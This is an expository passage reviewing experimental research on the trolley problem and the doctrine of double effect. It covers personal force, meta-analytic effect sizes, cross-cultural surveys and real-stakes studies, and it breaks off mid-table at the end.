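The contact principle does not distinguish touching someone from pushing them, which usually happen together. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) separated the two in *Pushing Moral Buttons* with four versions of Footbridge. The agent pushes the man with his hands, pushes him with a pole, drops him through a trapdoor using a switch beside him, or drops him through it using a switch some distance away. The researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston, and 468 of them each rated one version on a nine-point scale of moral acceptability.

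People rated pushing the man with a pole about as bad as pushing him by hand, so touching him made no reliable difference. Standing next to him made no reliable difference either. But people rated using the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch, with a standardized difference of 0.40. In both versions the agent stands close to the man without touching him, but only in the pole version does the agent use their own strength to push him.

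The pattern held in a different story, which 91 volunteers judged online. In this story, someone has to lighten a speedboat to reach five drowning swimmers, and the passenger who goes overboard cannot swim. On the scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 2.28 for pushing him out by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he tumbles off the back. Greene and colleagues concluded that personal force explained the earlier contact effect.

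In all of these versions, the agent harms the man as a means. To see whether force also matters when the harm is a side effect, Greene and colleagues gave each of 366 people one of four stories. Two were versions of Loop and Man-in-Front. In the other two, the agent has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will turn the trolley, and a man is in the way. In one, the agent runs into the man and knocks him off. In the other, the agent has to push him out of the way first.

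People rated the deliberate push as less acceptable than each of the other three acts, which did not differ reliably from one another. On average, they rated knocking a man to his death by running into him no worse than diverting a trolley towards him. Force affected the ratings only when the agent used it on purpose, and the researchers found no sign that using the man as a means mattered without force.

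But the man in the pushing story is only an obstacle, and if he vanished, the agent would reach the switch more easily. The plan requires the push but not the harm that follows, so his death is not a means in the sense that the trolley cases require. Greene and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that people were fairly lenient about the push because the agent does not use the man to stop the trolley. The experiment therefore crosses force with whether the agent harms the man through a deliberate act, which is close to the means principle but not the same.

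The comparison between Loop and Man-in-Front, which found no gap, had 152 people in one group and 74 in the other. With groups of this size, a true standardized difference of 0.2 would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten. Feltz and May put the 95% confidence interval at −0.30 to 0.26. Like Zimmerman's ratings, this is evidence against a gap as large as the one Hauser and colleagues found, but not against a smaller one.

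Greene and colleagues then reanalysed 19 of the stories from Cushman and colleagues' study, and here the means principle did matter without force. These are the average ratings, again from 1 to 7:

| | Harm as a side effect | Harm as a means | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 | 0.67 |
| Personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 | 1.61 |

The two factors interact. Using someone as a means lowers the rating more than twice as much when the agent also uses personal force, and force lowers the rating only when the harm is a means. When the harm is a side effect, the average rating is slightly higher with force, but not significantly so.

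This comparison covers more situations than the trolley experiment but is less tightly controlled. It compares averages for groups of different stories, not matched pairs, so some of the 0.67 could come from other differences between the groups. Together with the six matched pairs in the original study, it is still evidence that the means principle has an effect of its own. Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, attribute that effect largely to judgments of what the agent intended.

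The interaction is awkward for Mikhail's theory because a rule against intentional battery should apply whether the agent uses a pole or a trapdoor. The man suffers a battery either way. Greene and colleagues suggest instead that people react to an agent's plan to cause harm with their own muscles. Mikhail could reply that force makes the battery more obvious without being part of the rule, but he would then have to explain why force made no difference when the harm was a side effect.

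### Acting on the threat or on the victim

In Loop the agent moves the trolley, while in Footbridge the agent moves the man. Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, argue that this difference is an important reason people judge the cases differently. On their account, people concentrate on whatever the agent acts on and compare what happens to it with and without the action. If the agent turns a trolley, people compare the five it would have killed with the one it will kill now, and the action looks reasonable. If the agent moves a man, they compare his living with his dying and pay less attention to the five. Waldmann and Dieterich call this "intervention myopia".

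Their first experiment used four situations, each in two versions. In one situation, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. Someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, or could throw one guest onto the bomb. The others involved a train, a virus and a torpedo. Students at the University of Göttingen judged whether the person should act, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). In all four situations, they tended to favour acting on the threat and to oppose acting on the victim, with a very large standardized difference of 1.71. However, the means principle would predict the same result, because harm was a side effect of acting on the threat and a means when acting on the victim.

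The second experiment was designed to separate the two explanations. In it, 123 students read about a train heading for a bus with ten passengers. Saving the ten would seriously harm two people in another bus. In the first group's version, someone could turn the train onto a side track where the second bus stood. The second group's version was the same except that the side track looped back, so the ten would be saved only if the second bus stopped the train. In the third group's version, someone could push the second bus into the train's path by ramming a row of cars into the bus.

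| What the agent moves | Harm to the two people | Average rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| The train | Side effect | 4.85 |
| The train | Means | 4.74 |
| The second bus | Means | 3.73 |

Harm as a means made almost no difference to the rating when the agent moved the train, but moving the bus lowered it by about a point. No version involved personal contact, and the agent in the third version was several cars away from the victims. This is good evidence that what the agent acts on matters in its own right.

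It is weaker evidence against the means principle. Each group had only about 40 students, and Feltz and May's confidence interval for the first two is −0.33 to 0.54, which includes an effect as large as the one Hauser and colleagues found. The design also has no version in which the agent moves the victims and harms them as a side effect, so it cannot show whether the means principle matters when the agent acts on the victim. Waldmann and Dieterich acknowledge that many people may still think it immoral to use others as means.

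Two stories from the other experiments partly fill this gap. Dennis and Evan each pull a lever that drops a man onto the track, but the drop is a side effect in Dennis's case and a means in Evan's. People rated Dennis's act half a point higher. But Dennis also turns the boxcar, so the cases differ in more than whether the harm is a means. The runner who knocks a man off the footbridge also acts on the victim, yet people judged this no more harshly than Loop. Acting on the victim may therefore count against an agent mainly when the agent does it on purpose.

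The trapdoor versions of Footbridge support Waldmann and Dieterich's explanation more directly. People rated these versions around 5 out of 9 on average, about the same as deliberately pushing the man out of the way, which they rated below Loop. Both the trapdoor and Loop use a man to stop a trolley without personal force, but the trapdoor moves the man and the switch in Loop moves the trolley. Greene and colleagues offer a different explanation, that dropping someone onto a track is a further intentional harm before the trolley arrives. The ratings alone are not enough to choose between these explanations.

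Waldmann and Dieterich, like Greene and colleagues, attribute the gap that Hauser and colleagues found to the phrase "heavy object", which may make the man's use as a brake, and his death, more vivid. Both teams used different wording and found no reliable gap, which fits this explanation, but neither tested the same story with and without the phrase. Greene and colleagues also asked participants what would probably happen in real life and controlled for their answers. Participants who expected the plan to turn out worse than it does in the story tended to find it less acceptable, though they may have changed their expectations to fit their verdict.

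### Deaths that would have happened anyway

In all four standard trolley cases, the one man would live if the agent did nothing. In *Who Shalt Not Kill?*, Moore, Clark and Kane (2008) asked participants to rate how appropriate it would be to kill one person to save others in 24 dilemmas. In some, that person would die anyway. The dilemmas also differed in how physically direct the killing was, whether it was intentional, and whether the participant's own life was at risk. All four features affected the ratings.

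The effect of inevitability is hard to explain by the means principle alone. Suppose an overloaded lifeboat will sink and drown everyone aboard unless someone throws one man out. The plan requires removing him whether or not he would otherwise drown, so his role in it is the same. But the action leaves him worse off if he would otherwise have survived. The fourth condition of the full doctrine of double effect, which weighs the harm against the good, can account for this difference, but meeting it does not make an act permissible if the act fails the third. Matched cases therefore have to keep the victim's prospects without the action the same, as Loop and Man-in-Front do.

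The effect of intention in this study is an average over dilemmas that also varied in directness. For a comparison not confounded by personal contact, Feltz and May calculate a log odds ratio of −0.38, slightly in the opposite direction to what the means principle predicts. The interval, from −1.15 to 0.39, is compatible with no effect or a small one in the predicted direction, but not with one as large as Hauser and colleagues reported.

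## What 101 studies show when pooled

Most experiments on Loop and Man-in-Front had too few participants to distinguish a small effect from no effect. To address this, Feltz and May pooled 101 studies with a total of 24,058 participants. In the pooled data, people judged harm as a means more harshly than the same harm as a side effect, but the gap was less than half as large in studies where the agent did not touch the victim.

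### What went into the analysis

A study qualified if it compared judgments of both kinds of harm and asked what somebody should do. Database searches found 69 candidate papers, of which 50 had usable data. Appeals on blogs and mailing lists brought in 11 unpublished studies. These matter because journals prefer significant results, so averaging only published studies tends to overestimate the effect. Many of the stories participants judged were about life and death, but some were about pollution, lost money or damaged property.

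Feltz and May ran three analyses because the studies measured judgments in ways that do not convert neatly into one another. Some studies collected yes-or-no answers, some had different people rate each case, and some had the same people rate both cases. Each analysis gave larger studies more weight and allowed the true effect to differ from study to study. For the last group, the calculation also requires the correlation between a person's two ratings. No study had reported it, so Feltz and May assumed it was 0.5, which affects how precise the estimates look.

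They then sorted the studies by personal contact. A study counted as involving contact if the agent pushed or bumped the victim in the means case but not in the side-effect case. They chose this everyday notion of contact over narrower ones, such as personal force or battery, that belong to particular theories. The two authors coded the studies independently, agreed on 95% of them and settled the rest by discussion. In their list, 72 of the 101 studies involve contact and 29 do not.

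### The effect with and without contact

| Kind of data | Studies | Overall effect | With contact | Without contact (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, same people judge both cases (standardized mean change) | 31 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) |
| Ratings, different people judge each case (standardized difference) | 40 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.80) |
| Yes-or-no answers (log odds ratio) | 30 | 1.59 | about 1.97 (printed as 2.97) | 0.78 (0.13 to 1.44) |

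The abstract calls the overall difference small, while the discussion calls it medium to large. By the usual conventions, the second description is more accurate, but the overall figures are not very informative because they depend on how many of the studies involved a push. The last column is more informative about the means principle. All three of its intervals exclude zero, two of them narrowly.

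A log odds ratio of 0.78 is an odds ratio of 2.18. If 70% of people permit the act when the harm is a side effect, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Dividing by 2.18 gives odds of 1.07 when the harm is a means, or about 52% support (1.07 / 2.07). Support falls by 18 points, but a slim majority still permits the act. The interval is wide, and support would fall only to 67% at one end but to 36% at the other.

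For studies with contact, the accepted manuscript gives a log odds ratio of 2.97, which it converts to an odds ratio of 19.48. The arithmetic strongly suggests that the first digit is wrong and the log odds ratio should be 1.97. The printed 95% interval runs from 1.50 to 2.45, which excludes 2.97 and has a midpoint of 1.97. The *z* value of 8.14, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, also gives 1.97. The test comparing studies with and without contact is consistent with this, since its printed value is 8.25 and an estimate of 2.97 would have made it about 28. The abstract that Feltz and May published in *Cognition* repeats the three overall effects but doesn't report results with and without contact separately, so it can't settle the matter.

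The corrected odds ratio is about 7, which is still a large effect of contact but much smaller than the manuscript's 19.48. If 70% of people permit the act as a side effect, a ratio of 7 means that about 25% would permit it as a means with contact, while a ratio of 19.48 means that 11% would.

The estimate of 0.41 without contact also looks a little high. It comes from nine studies, including a small 2010 experiment by Waldmann and Wiegmann that found a difference of 2.52, the largest among all the studies in which different people rated each case. The simple average of the other eight is about 0.23, close to the 0.24 from studies in which the same people rated both cases.

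### How far to trust the averages

In each of the three analyses, between 92% and 95% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance differences in who took part. Among the ratings by different people, the effects range from −0.87, a clear gap opposite to the expected direction, to the 2.52 just mentioned. Contact accounts for a significant part of this spread. Because the pooled figure averages over quite different stories and samples, it is a poor prediction of the next experiment's result.

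Feltz and May also looked for publication bias and found no significant sign of it in any of the three analyses. When disappointing results go unpublished, the small studies that are published tend to show larger effects than the big ones. They also calculated that it would take more than 9,000 unseen studies with no effect to make even the most vulnerable of the three averages non-significant, though they admit that such numbers are hard to interpret. Both checks offer limited reassurance because they pool all the studies of each type, including those about pushing a man off a bridge, where the effect is not in doubt. Bias would matter most for the small effect found without physical contact, which Feltz and May did not check separately.

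*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) provides a better check. It had many laboratories repeat well-known psychology experiments, including both of Hauser and colleagues' trolley comparisons.

| | Side effect: permissible | Means: permissible | Odds ratio | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch and Footbridge | 71% | 17% | 11.5 | 6,842 |
| Man-in-Front and Loop | 64% | 53% | 1.6 | 7,923 |

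Both gaps are still present, though smaller than the originals. In the second pair, the standardized difference is 0.25, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.30, and it was about the same whether or not people already knew the trolley problem. This is by far the most precise estimate for a pair without contact, and it agrees well with the pooled figures that exclude the outlier.

It also explains the failed replications, since the three rating studies that found no gap are consistent with an effect of 0.25. Feltz and May had suspected that such studies were too small, and they were probably right. One doubt remains, because Klein and colleagues reused the original stories, including the "heavy object" wording in Loop.

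### Three readings of the split

What contact does to the means principle is harder to say, and Feltz and May leave the question open between three answers.

The sceptical answer is that the principle plays no part of its own in moral thinking. Greene holds that acting, using personal force and harming as a means together make up a typical act of violence, which sets off a mental alarm, rather than each counting separately. On this view, the small effect found without contact is a kind of error and a poor basis for a theory. Defenders of double effect would then lose one of their main arguments, that the doctrine captures what people already believe. Feltz and May doubt this answer because the effect persists without contact, and the replication makes the effect harder to dismiss. Some studies also find it where nobody is violent, as when someone sacrifices another person's property.

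An answer more favorable to double effect is that people do care whether a harm is a means, and contact only helps them notice when it is. Feltz and May compare this to seeing that something is red. You need your eyes open to see it, but that isn't your reason for calling it red. Similarly, a push may draw attention to the victim's role in the plan without being what people object to. However, defenders of double effect have never supposed that the distinction is hard to notice. If this answer is right, a story that makes the victim's role obvious should produce a large gap even when nobody touches him.

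The third answer, which has several versions, is that the combination matters. People may react to violence, of which harming as a means is one ingredient. They may react to how deeply the agent is involved in the harm, with using someone and touching someone both counting as involvement. Or the average may combine two groups of people. If half the population drew the distinction strongly, with a difference of 1, and the other half ignored it, the average would be 0.5. The average without contact is lower than that, so the group that draws the distinction strongly would have to be closer to a quarter of the population.

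A last version limits the principle to certain norms. It may matter little when lives are at stake, since we hardly think anyone is entitled to risk another person's death either way. It may matter more when the harm is pollution or a broken vase. Feltz's own experiments on euthanasia fit this version. People judged a doctor's act about the same whether the death was a means or a foreseen side effect, and cared much more about whether the patient had asked to die. The pooled studies included too few on lesser harms to test the idea.

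### Do the two factors multiply or just add up?

A simpler possibility than any of these is that using the victim and touching him lower the rating independently. In the contact studies, the agent touches the victim only in the means case, so the gap between the means and side-effect cases includes both effects. If using someone lowered a rating by 0.24 and pushing him lowered it by another 0.47, the total would be 0.71, which is the pooled figure, without any interaction between the two factors. Sorting studies by contact cannot distinguish this possibility from the third answer. To do that, researchers have to vary both factors in the same experiment, as Greene and colleagues did when they found that force mattered only if the harm was intended.

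Two later projects did so on a large scale, and their results conflict. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments in 45 countries. In Western countries, personal force lowered the rating by 1.23 points more, on a nine-point scale, when the harm was intended than when it was not. In a second story, about a speedboat, the difference was 0.64 points. In other countries, the evidence for an interaction was mixed or inconclusive. Bago and colleagues also found that people objected to harm as a means when no personal force was involved, but they compared the ordinary Switch case with one in which a trapdoor drops the man onto the track, so the agent acts on the trolley in one story and on the victim in the other.

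McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024), in *To beckon or not to beckon*, found something closer to addition. Their first experiment, with 305 students, involved no physical contact. In the means version, an onlooker can wave or beckon to one man, who steps onto the track and stops the trolley with his body. In the side-effect version, the onlooker gestures to the five workers in danger, who step clear, but another worker sees the gesture and walks into the trolley's path. On a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), the average rating was 3.22 for the means version and 5.02 for the side-effect version. The standardized difference was about 1.1, as large as the pooled effect with contact.

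A large gap can therefore occur without a push. The friendlier answer predicts this, since the man's role is obvious when the agent calls him onto the track. But the comparison is not a pure test of the means principle, because the agent lures the victim in one version and warns the five in the other, and Waldmann and Dieterich would expect that difference to affect judgments by itself.

The second experiment, with 2,213 people, varied both factors across stories about a trolley, a bus, an escalator and a car. The researchers' statistical model gives these shares of people who would act:

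| | Harm as a side effect | Harm as a means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 79% | 55% |
| Personal force | 67% | 47% |

Using the victim lowers approval by 24 points without force and 20 points with it. If anything, using the victim matters slightly less when force is involved, which is the opposite of what Greene and colleagues found. McHugh and colleagues advise caution about this interaction. Another reason for caution is that the four combinations of the two factors contain different mixtures of stories, since the bus story always involves force and the car story never does. In a separate check, the means principle made no significant difference in the car story.

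The bus story is the most useful of the four because the agent pushes a man in both versions. A suicide bomber is about to board. In the means version, the agent can shove a fellow passenger into the bomber. In the side-effect version, the agent can shove the passenger aside to block the door. The passenger dies in the blast either way. 72% of people would act when the death is a side effect and 56% when it is a means. The odds ratio is 2.0, almost the same as the pooled figure for dilemmas without contact. If force multiplied the effect of using someone, this gap should have been much wider. Most people would push the man into the bomber, although the act combines personal force with harm as a means, as Footbridge does.

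## Children, philosophers, other countries and real behaviour

Most participants in the experiments so far were adults in Western countries, and nearly all judged hypothetical events. Later studies found that people in dozens of countries rank Switch, Loop and Footbridge in the same order, but accept the sacrifice much more often in some countries than in others. People's judgments about these stories are at best a rough guide to what they do when someone may really get hurt.

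### The same order in 42 countries

The largest survey came from Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Its optional "Classic" mode showed visitors illustrated versions of Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order and asked what a man in blue should do. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of about 70,000 people in ten languages. It included only countries where at least 200 people had judged all three cases. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries.

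Comparing Switch and Loop is more relevant to the means principle, because the man in blue flips a switch in both. The nine-point gap corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7, close to the 1.6 that *Many Labs 2* found for Man-in-Front and Loop. Awad and colleagues' version of Loop doesn't call the victim a "heavy object", so that phrase can't explain their gap. But Switch and Loop aren't perfectly matched either, because the side track rejoins the main line only in Loop, where the reader also has to believe that one person's body can stop a boxcar.

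The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large, and it varied more. Among the countries with the most participants, the gap between Switch and Loop was much the same, while the gap between Loop and Footbridge still differed widely. Awad and colleagues infer that culture strongly influences responses to Footbridge. If they are right, the small effect of using someone as a means varies less across the world than the large effect of pushing him.

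The website's visitors were far from typical of their countries. Of the about 20,000 who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had a college education. A young graduate in Brazil who enjoys online moral puzzles may have more in common with a similar graduate in Japan than with an older farmer in Brazil. The unusual sample may also help explain why 51% would push the man, compared with 17% who found this permissible in *Many Labs 2*. Awad and colleagues mention another possible reason, that younger generations have become more accepting of such sacrifices.

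People in Eastern countries were generally less willing to sacrifice the one person. Researchers have often compared the United States with China or Japan, which exaggerates the difference, because Americans are among the most willing in the West and Chinese and Japanese people are among the least willing in the East. Willingness was also higher in countries with high "relational mobility", where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.67 for the three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, and that this harms them more where lost friends are hard to replace. This is still a conjecture, because the Asian countries account for most of the pattern and the experiments on trustworthiness all took place in Western countries.

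In all 45 countries that Bago and colleagues studied, people were more favourable to the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge, according to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas. People in the Eastern, Southern and Western groups of countries all judged an act more harshly when it involved personal force. The interaction between force and intention was clear only in the Western group, because in the other two it depended on which participants the researchers excluded. Bago and colleagues found no strong link between the judgments and how individualist or collectivist people were.

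### Rural Maya and preschool children

Internet users around the world share much of the same schooling, news and entertainment, so a pattern they have in common could still come from shared culture. For *Mayan Morality* (2010), Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser put the dilemmas to people in a more isolated setting, a rural farming community in Mexico, in the local Mayan language, Tseltal. The villagers judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, as people elsewhere do. But they did not judge harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions, although a more educated and less rural Mayan group did. Their answers to follow-up questions suggested that the villagers had understood the stories and saw actions as more of a cause of the harm than omissions.

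This is surprising, because the action principle had the larger effect in Cushman and colleagues' web experiment, and people could state it much more easily. Perhaps people learn to condemn actions more than omissions partly from explicit teaching, and acquire the distinction between means and side effects in some other way. One village is not much evidence for this, but we would expect the opposite result if the means principle were a refinement people learn through education.

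Studies of other small communities show that the overall level of acceptance can vary a lot, so we can't predict it just from knowing that a society is small and rural. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of the sacrifice among people who live by small-scale farming in Nicaragua. But *Beyond Trolleyology* notes that Indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less favourable to such sacrifices than Canadians.

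The best-known experiments with young children tested the effect of personal contact, not the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. In *The Contact Principle and Utilitarian Moral Judgments in Young Children* (2010), Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian asked children aged three to five whether it was right to hurt one person to save five. Most said yes when nobody had to touch the victim, but thought it wrong when somebody did. Children therefore object to harmful contact before they start school, though by the age of three they have already been told many times not to push people. An objection to pushing doesn't show whether a child also objects to using the victim as a means, so these results don't provide the early evidence for a double-effect rule that nativists need.

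Awad and colleagues think basic cognitive processes explain the shared order of the trolley cases better than cultural norms do. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this explanation. The objection is fair, because an innate moral grammar would produce a shared order, but so would parents everywhere scolding children mainly for harm they meant to cause. The results do make it unlikely that people absorbed the pattern from one religious or legal tradition, such as the Catholic one that produced the doctrine of double effect.

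### Philosophers and the order of the cases

A philosopher might reply that the untrained public is a poor guide to what is right, and that we should look at the judgments of people who have thought about these cases for years. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* discusses this reply, known as the "expertise defense". If the defense is correct, irrelevant details should influence philosophers less than they influence other people.

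Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the prediction by changing the order in which people read the cases. Their participants were professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Some cases were trolley problems. Others contrasted actions with omissions, or lucky with unlucky wrongdoers, such as a drunk driver who gets home safely and one who kills somebody. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by about the same amount.

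The order of the cases affected verdicts on Switch more than verdicts on Footbridge. People who read Footbridge first were more likely to judge the two cases alike than people who read Switch first. Some of them apparently became stricter about the switch after condemning the push. Thomson also became stricter about Switch, though she gave arguments for her change of mind.

The order of the cases also influenced which principles philosophers accepted afterwards. Those who read Footbridge first were less likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect. The order of the drunk-driver cases, which have nothing to do with the doctrine, also affected how many philosophers endorsed it. Among non-philosophers, the order of the trolley cases did not affect endorsement of the doctrine, but the order of the action and omission cases affected whether they endorsed a principle distinguishing actions from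 omissions. The researchers called the evidence on principles tentative, which seems right given how inconsistent it is.

In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether expertise and reflection reduce order effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering each question and told them to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. The order effects were at least as large among philosophers as among the other participants. The delay didn't reduce the effects, and they were no smaller among people who knew the trolley problem, said they already had a stable opinion on it or considered themselves experts on it.

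Philosophers could be right that harm as a means differs morally from harm as a side effect, even if the order of the stories sways their judgments. But our judgments about such stories are weaker evidence for double effect if they depend on which story came first, and weaker still if some experts choose the principle to match the verdicts they have just given.

### Choosing when the harm seems real

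In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) built a version of Switch with live animals. Students at Ghent University in Belgium first rated ten hypothetical dilemmas online. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect the shock to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of this situation and said whether they would press the button.

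In the laboratory, 84% of students pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the choice said they would. Students who had rated sacrifices more favourably in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press an imaginary button (odds ratio 2.14). The ratings did not significantly predict who pressed the real button (odds ratio 1.35), but students who had favoured sacrifices pressed it faster, had fewer doubts and were less uncomfortable.

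This evidence of a gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do is weaker than it first seems. Only about 30 students refused to press the real button, so there was little variation to predict. The students were also suspicious. On average, they thought there was a 55% chance that no shock would come, though excluding the 12 who were certain that none would come did not change the results.

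Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in the other do not show that the groups differ significantly. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant, but the test had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Plunkett and Greene (2019) found a borderline link with the real choice (p = 0.077) when they used the difference between each student's ratings of acting and of not acting. Bostyn and Roets (2019) rejected that measure as flawed, but accepted Evans and Brandt's point and called their own study "far from conclusive".

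Plunkett and Greene also argued that the experiment judged trolley dilemmas by the wrong standard. Researchers use the dilemmas to find out why the same person accepts Switch and rejects Footbridge, and they can do this without predicting who will press a button. Plunkett and Greene wrote that faulting the dilemmas for not predicting behaviour is like faulting an optical illusion for not measuring eyesight. This is a good defence of the experiments on the means principle, which compare cases rather than people, but it doesn't justify inferring how a person will act from their verdicts.

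Others defended the study of verdicts for their own sake. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) noted that few of us ever face such a choice, but all of us judge people who do. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, objected that they had already run versions with real stakes, including one in which participants decided which children would receive donated meals. Bostyn and Roets replied that taking away a benefit the experiment had created is unlike inflicting pain on a creature in the same room.

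Bostyn and a larger team then replaced the mice with people. Two volunteers, who were working with the researchers, would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to a third, and this time the shocks were real. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024) reported on 438 participants in *Beyond Hypotheticals*, and a later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covered 794 across two studies. Unlike in the mouse experiment, answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted the choice. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

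Some participants had to walk up to the third volunteer and press a button on that person's shoulder, while others could act from a distance. This made no significant difference to what they chose. The result is consistent with Greene and colleagues' earlier finding that neither touching the victim nor standing close mattered without a push, since pressing the button takes hardly any force.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, so even a sincere first choice was a poor guide to the second. Many wanted to share the pain fairly. Others reasoned that the two volunteers at least had each other, or that fate had decided who sat where. Standard trolley stories leave out nearly all of these considerations because they have no earlier round and their victims have no history.

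Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, used money instead of pain. In an online game, 301 people decided whether a trolley should destroy the one-dollar bonuses of participants on the main track or those on a side track. All 301 had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, and those who had consistently chosen the smaller loss were more likely to do so with real money (one-tailed p = 0.003). This link may partly reflect carefulness, because one track was empty in some rounds and an inattentive player could destroy bonuses needlessly. Players who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers made fewer of these needless choices, and Dickinson suggests that this ability may connect the two sets of answers.

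In the experiments with mice, shocks and bonuses, the participant diverts a threat from more victims to fewer, as in Switch, so the harm is always a side effect. These studies give some evidence on whether people who approve of a sacrifice will carry one out, but none on whether people avoid using someone as a means when the harm is real. Dickinson's game could test this with little change. The side track would loop back, as in Loop, and the trolley would stop only if it hit somebody's bonus on the way.

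## How the distinction enters a judgment: Cushman's work and its rivals

People judge harm as a means somewhat more harshly than the same harm as a side effect, but the experiments described so far do not show why. Mikhail attributes the difference to an unconscious moral rule about plans. The psychologist Fiery Cushman, who helped to run many of the trolley experiments, has proposed two explanations that do not need such a rule. One is that people see a harm as more intentional when the plan depends on it. The other is that they have learned from experience to avoid harming people on purpose. Joshua Greene offers the main alternative, which explains the trolley verdicts by a conflict between emotion and reasoning.

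### Judging intention when nothing is at stake

If John rolls a ball at some pins, he seems to cause their fall more than Jane does if she merely lets a rolling ball go past. People can judge this without a moral rule. If a child were in place of the pins, John would look worse than Jane, perhaps only because he seems to have done more to cause the injury. Cushman and Young proposed that the action principle works this way, and that the means principle works similarly but through intention, which they called the "derived" model. In the rival "basic" model, a specifically moral rule refers directly to means and side effects.

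Researchers can ask people how far the agent intended the harm and compare the answers with their verdicts, but the verdicts also affect the answers. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Mark Alicke, people held a driver more responsible for a crash if he was racing home to hide cocaine than if he was racing home to hide an anniversary present. Cushman and Young therefore rewrote the stories from the 2006 web experiment so that nothing important was at stake. In one original story, Ed is rushing five sick people to hospital when a cord hanging from his car knocks a climber off a cliff. In the new version, Ed is late for the theatre and the cord knocks a rock off the cliff.

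Twenty people judged the original stories and another 20 judged the harmless ones. They rated how much the agent caused the outcome and how much he intended it, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all), and whether the act was forbidden (1), permissible (4) or obligatory (7). These are the average ratings for the harmless stories, where a lower number means more cause or more intention:

| Pair of stories | Cause | Intention | Moral rating |
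|---|---|---|---|
| Action / omission | 1.80 / 3.79 | 3.02 / 3.71 | 4.13 / 4.11 |
| Means / side effect | 2.71 / 2.66 | 2.88 / 4.03 | 4.17 / 4.12 |
| Contact / no contact | 1.68 / 1.83 | 3.05 / 3.00 | 4.07 / 4.08 |

The moral ratings were all close to "permissible", as expected for scenarios about rocks and theatre tickets. People still rated an event as more intended when it was a means than when it was a side effect, by 1.15 points on average and in all six pairs, but they did not rate it as more caused. Actions and omissions differed more in ratings of cause than of intention.

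In the original stories, where people could die, participants judged that the agent intended and caused the harm more when it was a means than when it was a side effect. The difference in judgments of causation disappeared when nothing was at stake, so it probably resulted from the moral verdict. The difference in judgments of intention remained, so disapproval of the agent cannot fully explain it. The sample was small, but each person judged 30 stories, and the standardized difference of 0.90 is large.

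### From intention to verdict

This shows that the means distinction affects how people see intention. The derived model also requires that perceived intention affects the verdict. Psychologists call a variable that passes on an effect in this way a mediator.

The usual test for a mediator is statistical. Suppose people rate an act 0.6 points lower when the harm is a means. The researcher compares people who saw the same amount of intention and finds that a gap of only 0.2 points remains. The researcher then attributes the other 0.4 points, two thirds of the effect, to differences in perceived intention.

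Such an analysis cannot prove that judgments of intention influence verdicts. The results would be the same if people condemned the act first and then inferred a worse intention, or if something else, such as disgust, influenced both answers. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because the researcher assigns only the story, not how much intention each reader sees in it. Cushman and Young knew that verdicts influence ratings of intention, so instead of running this analysis, they removed the intention or the harm from the story and checked whether the means distinction still had an effect.

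In this second experiment, 500 visitors to the Moral Sense Test website each judged four stories. One is about a burglar running from a policeman. In the means version, a barrel hits a bystander, and the burglar gets away because the policeman has to stop and help. In the side-effect version, the policeman has to dive out of the barrel's way, and the barrel also happens to hit a bystander. Depending on the version, the burglar expects the harm and causes it, expects harm that never comes, or causes it by accident. Participants rated how wrong his behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The averages across all four stories were:

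| | Means | Side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
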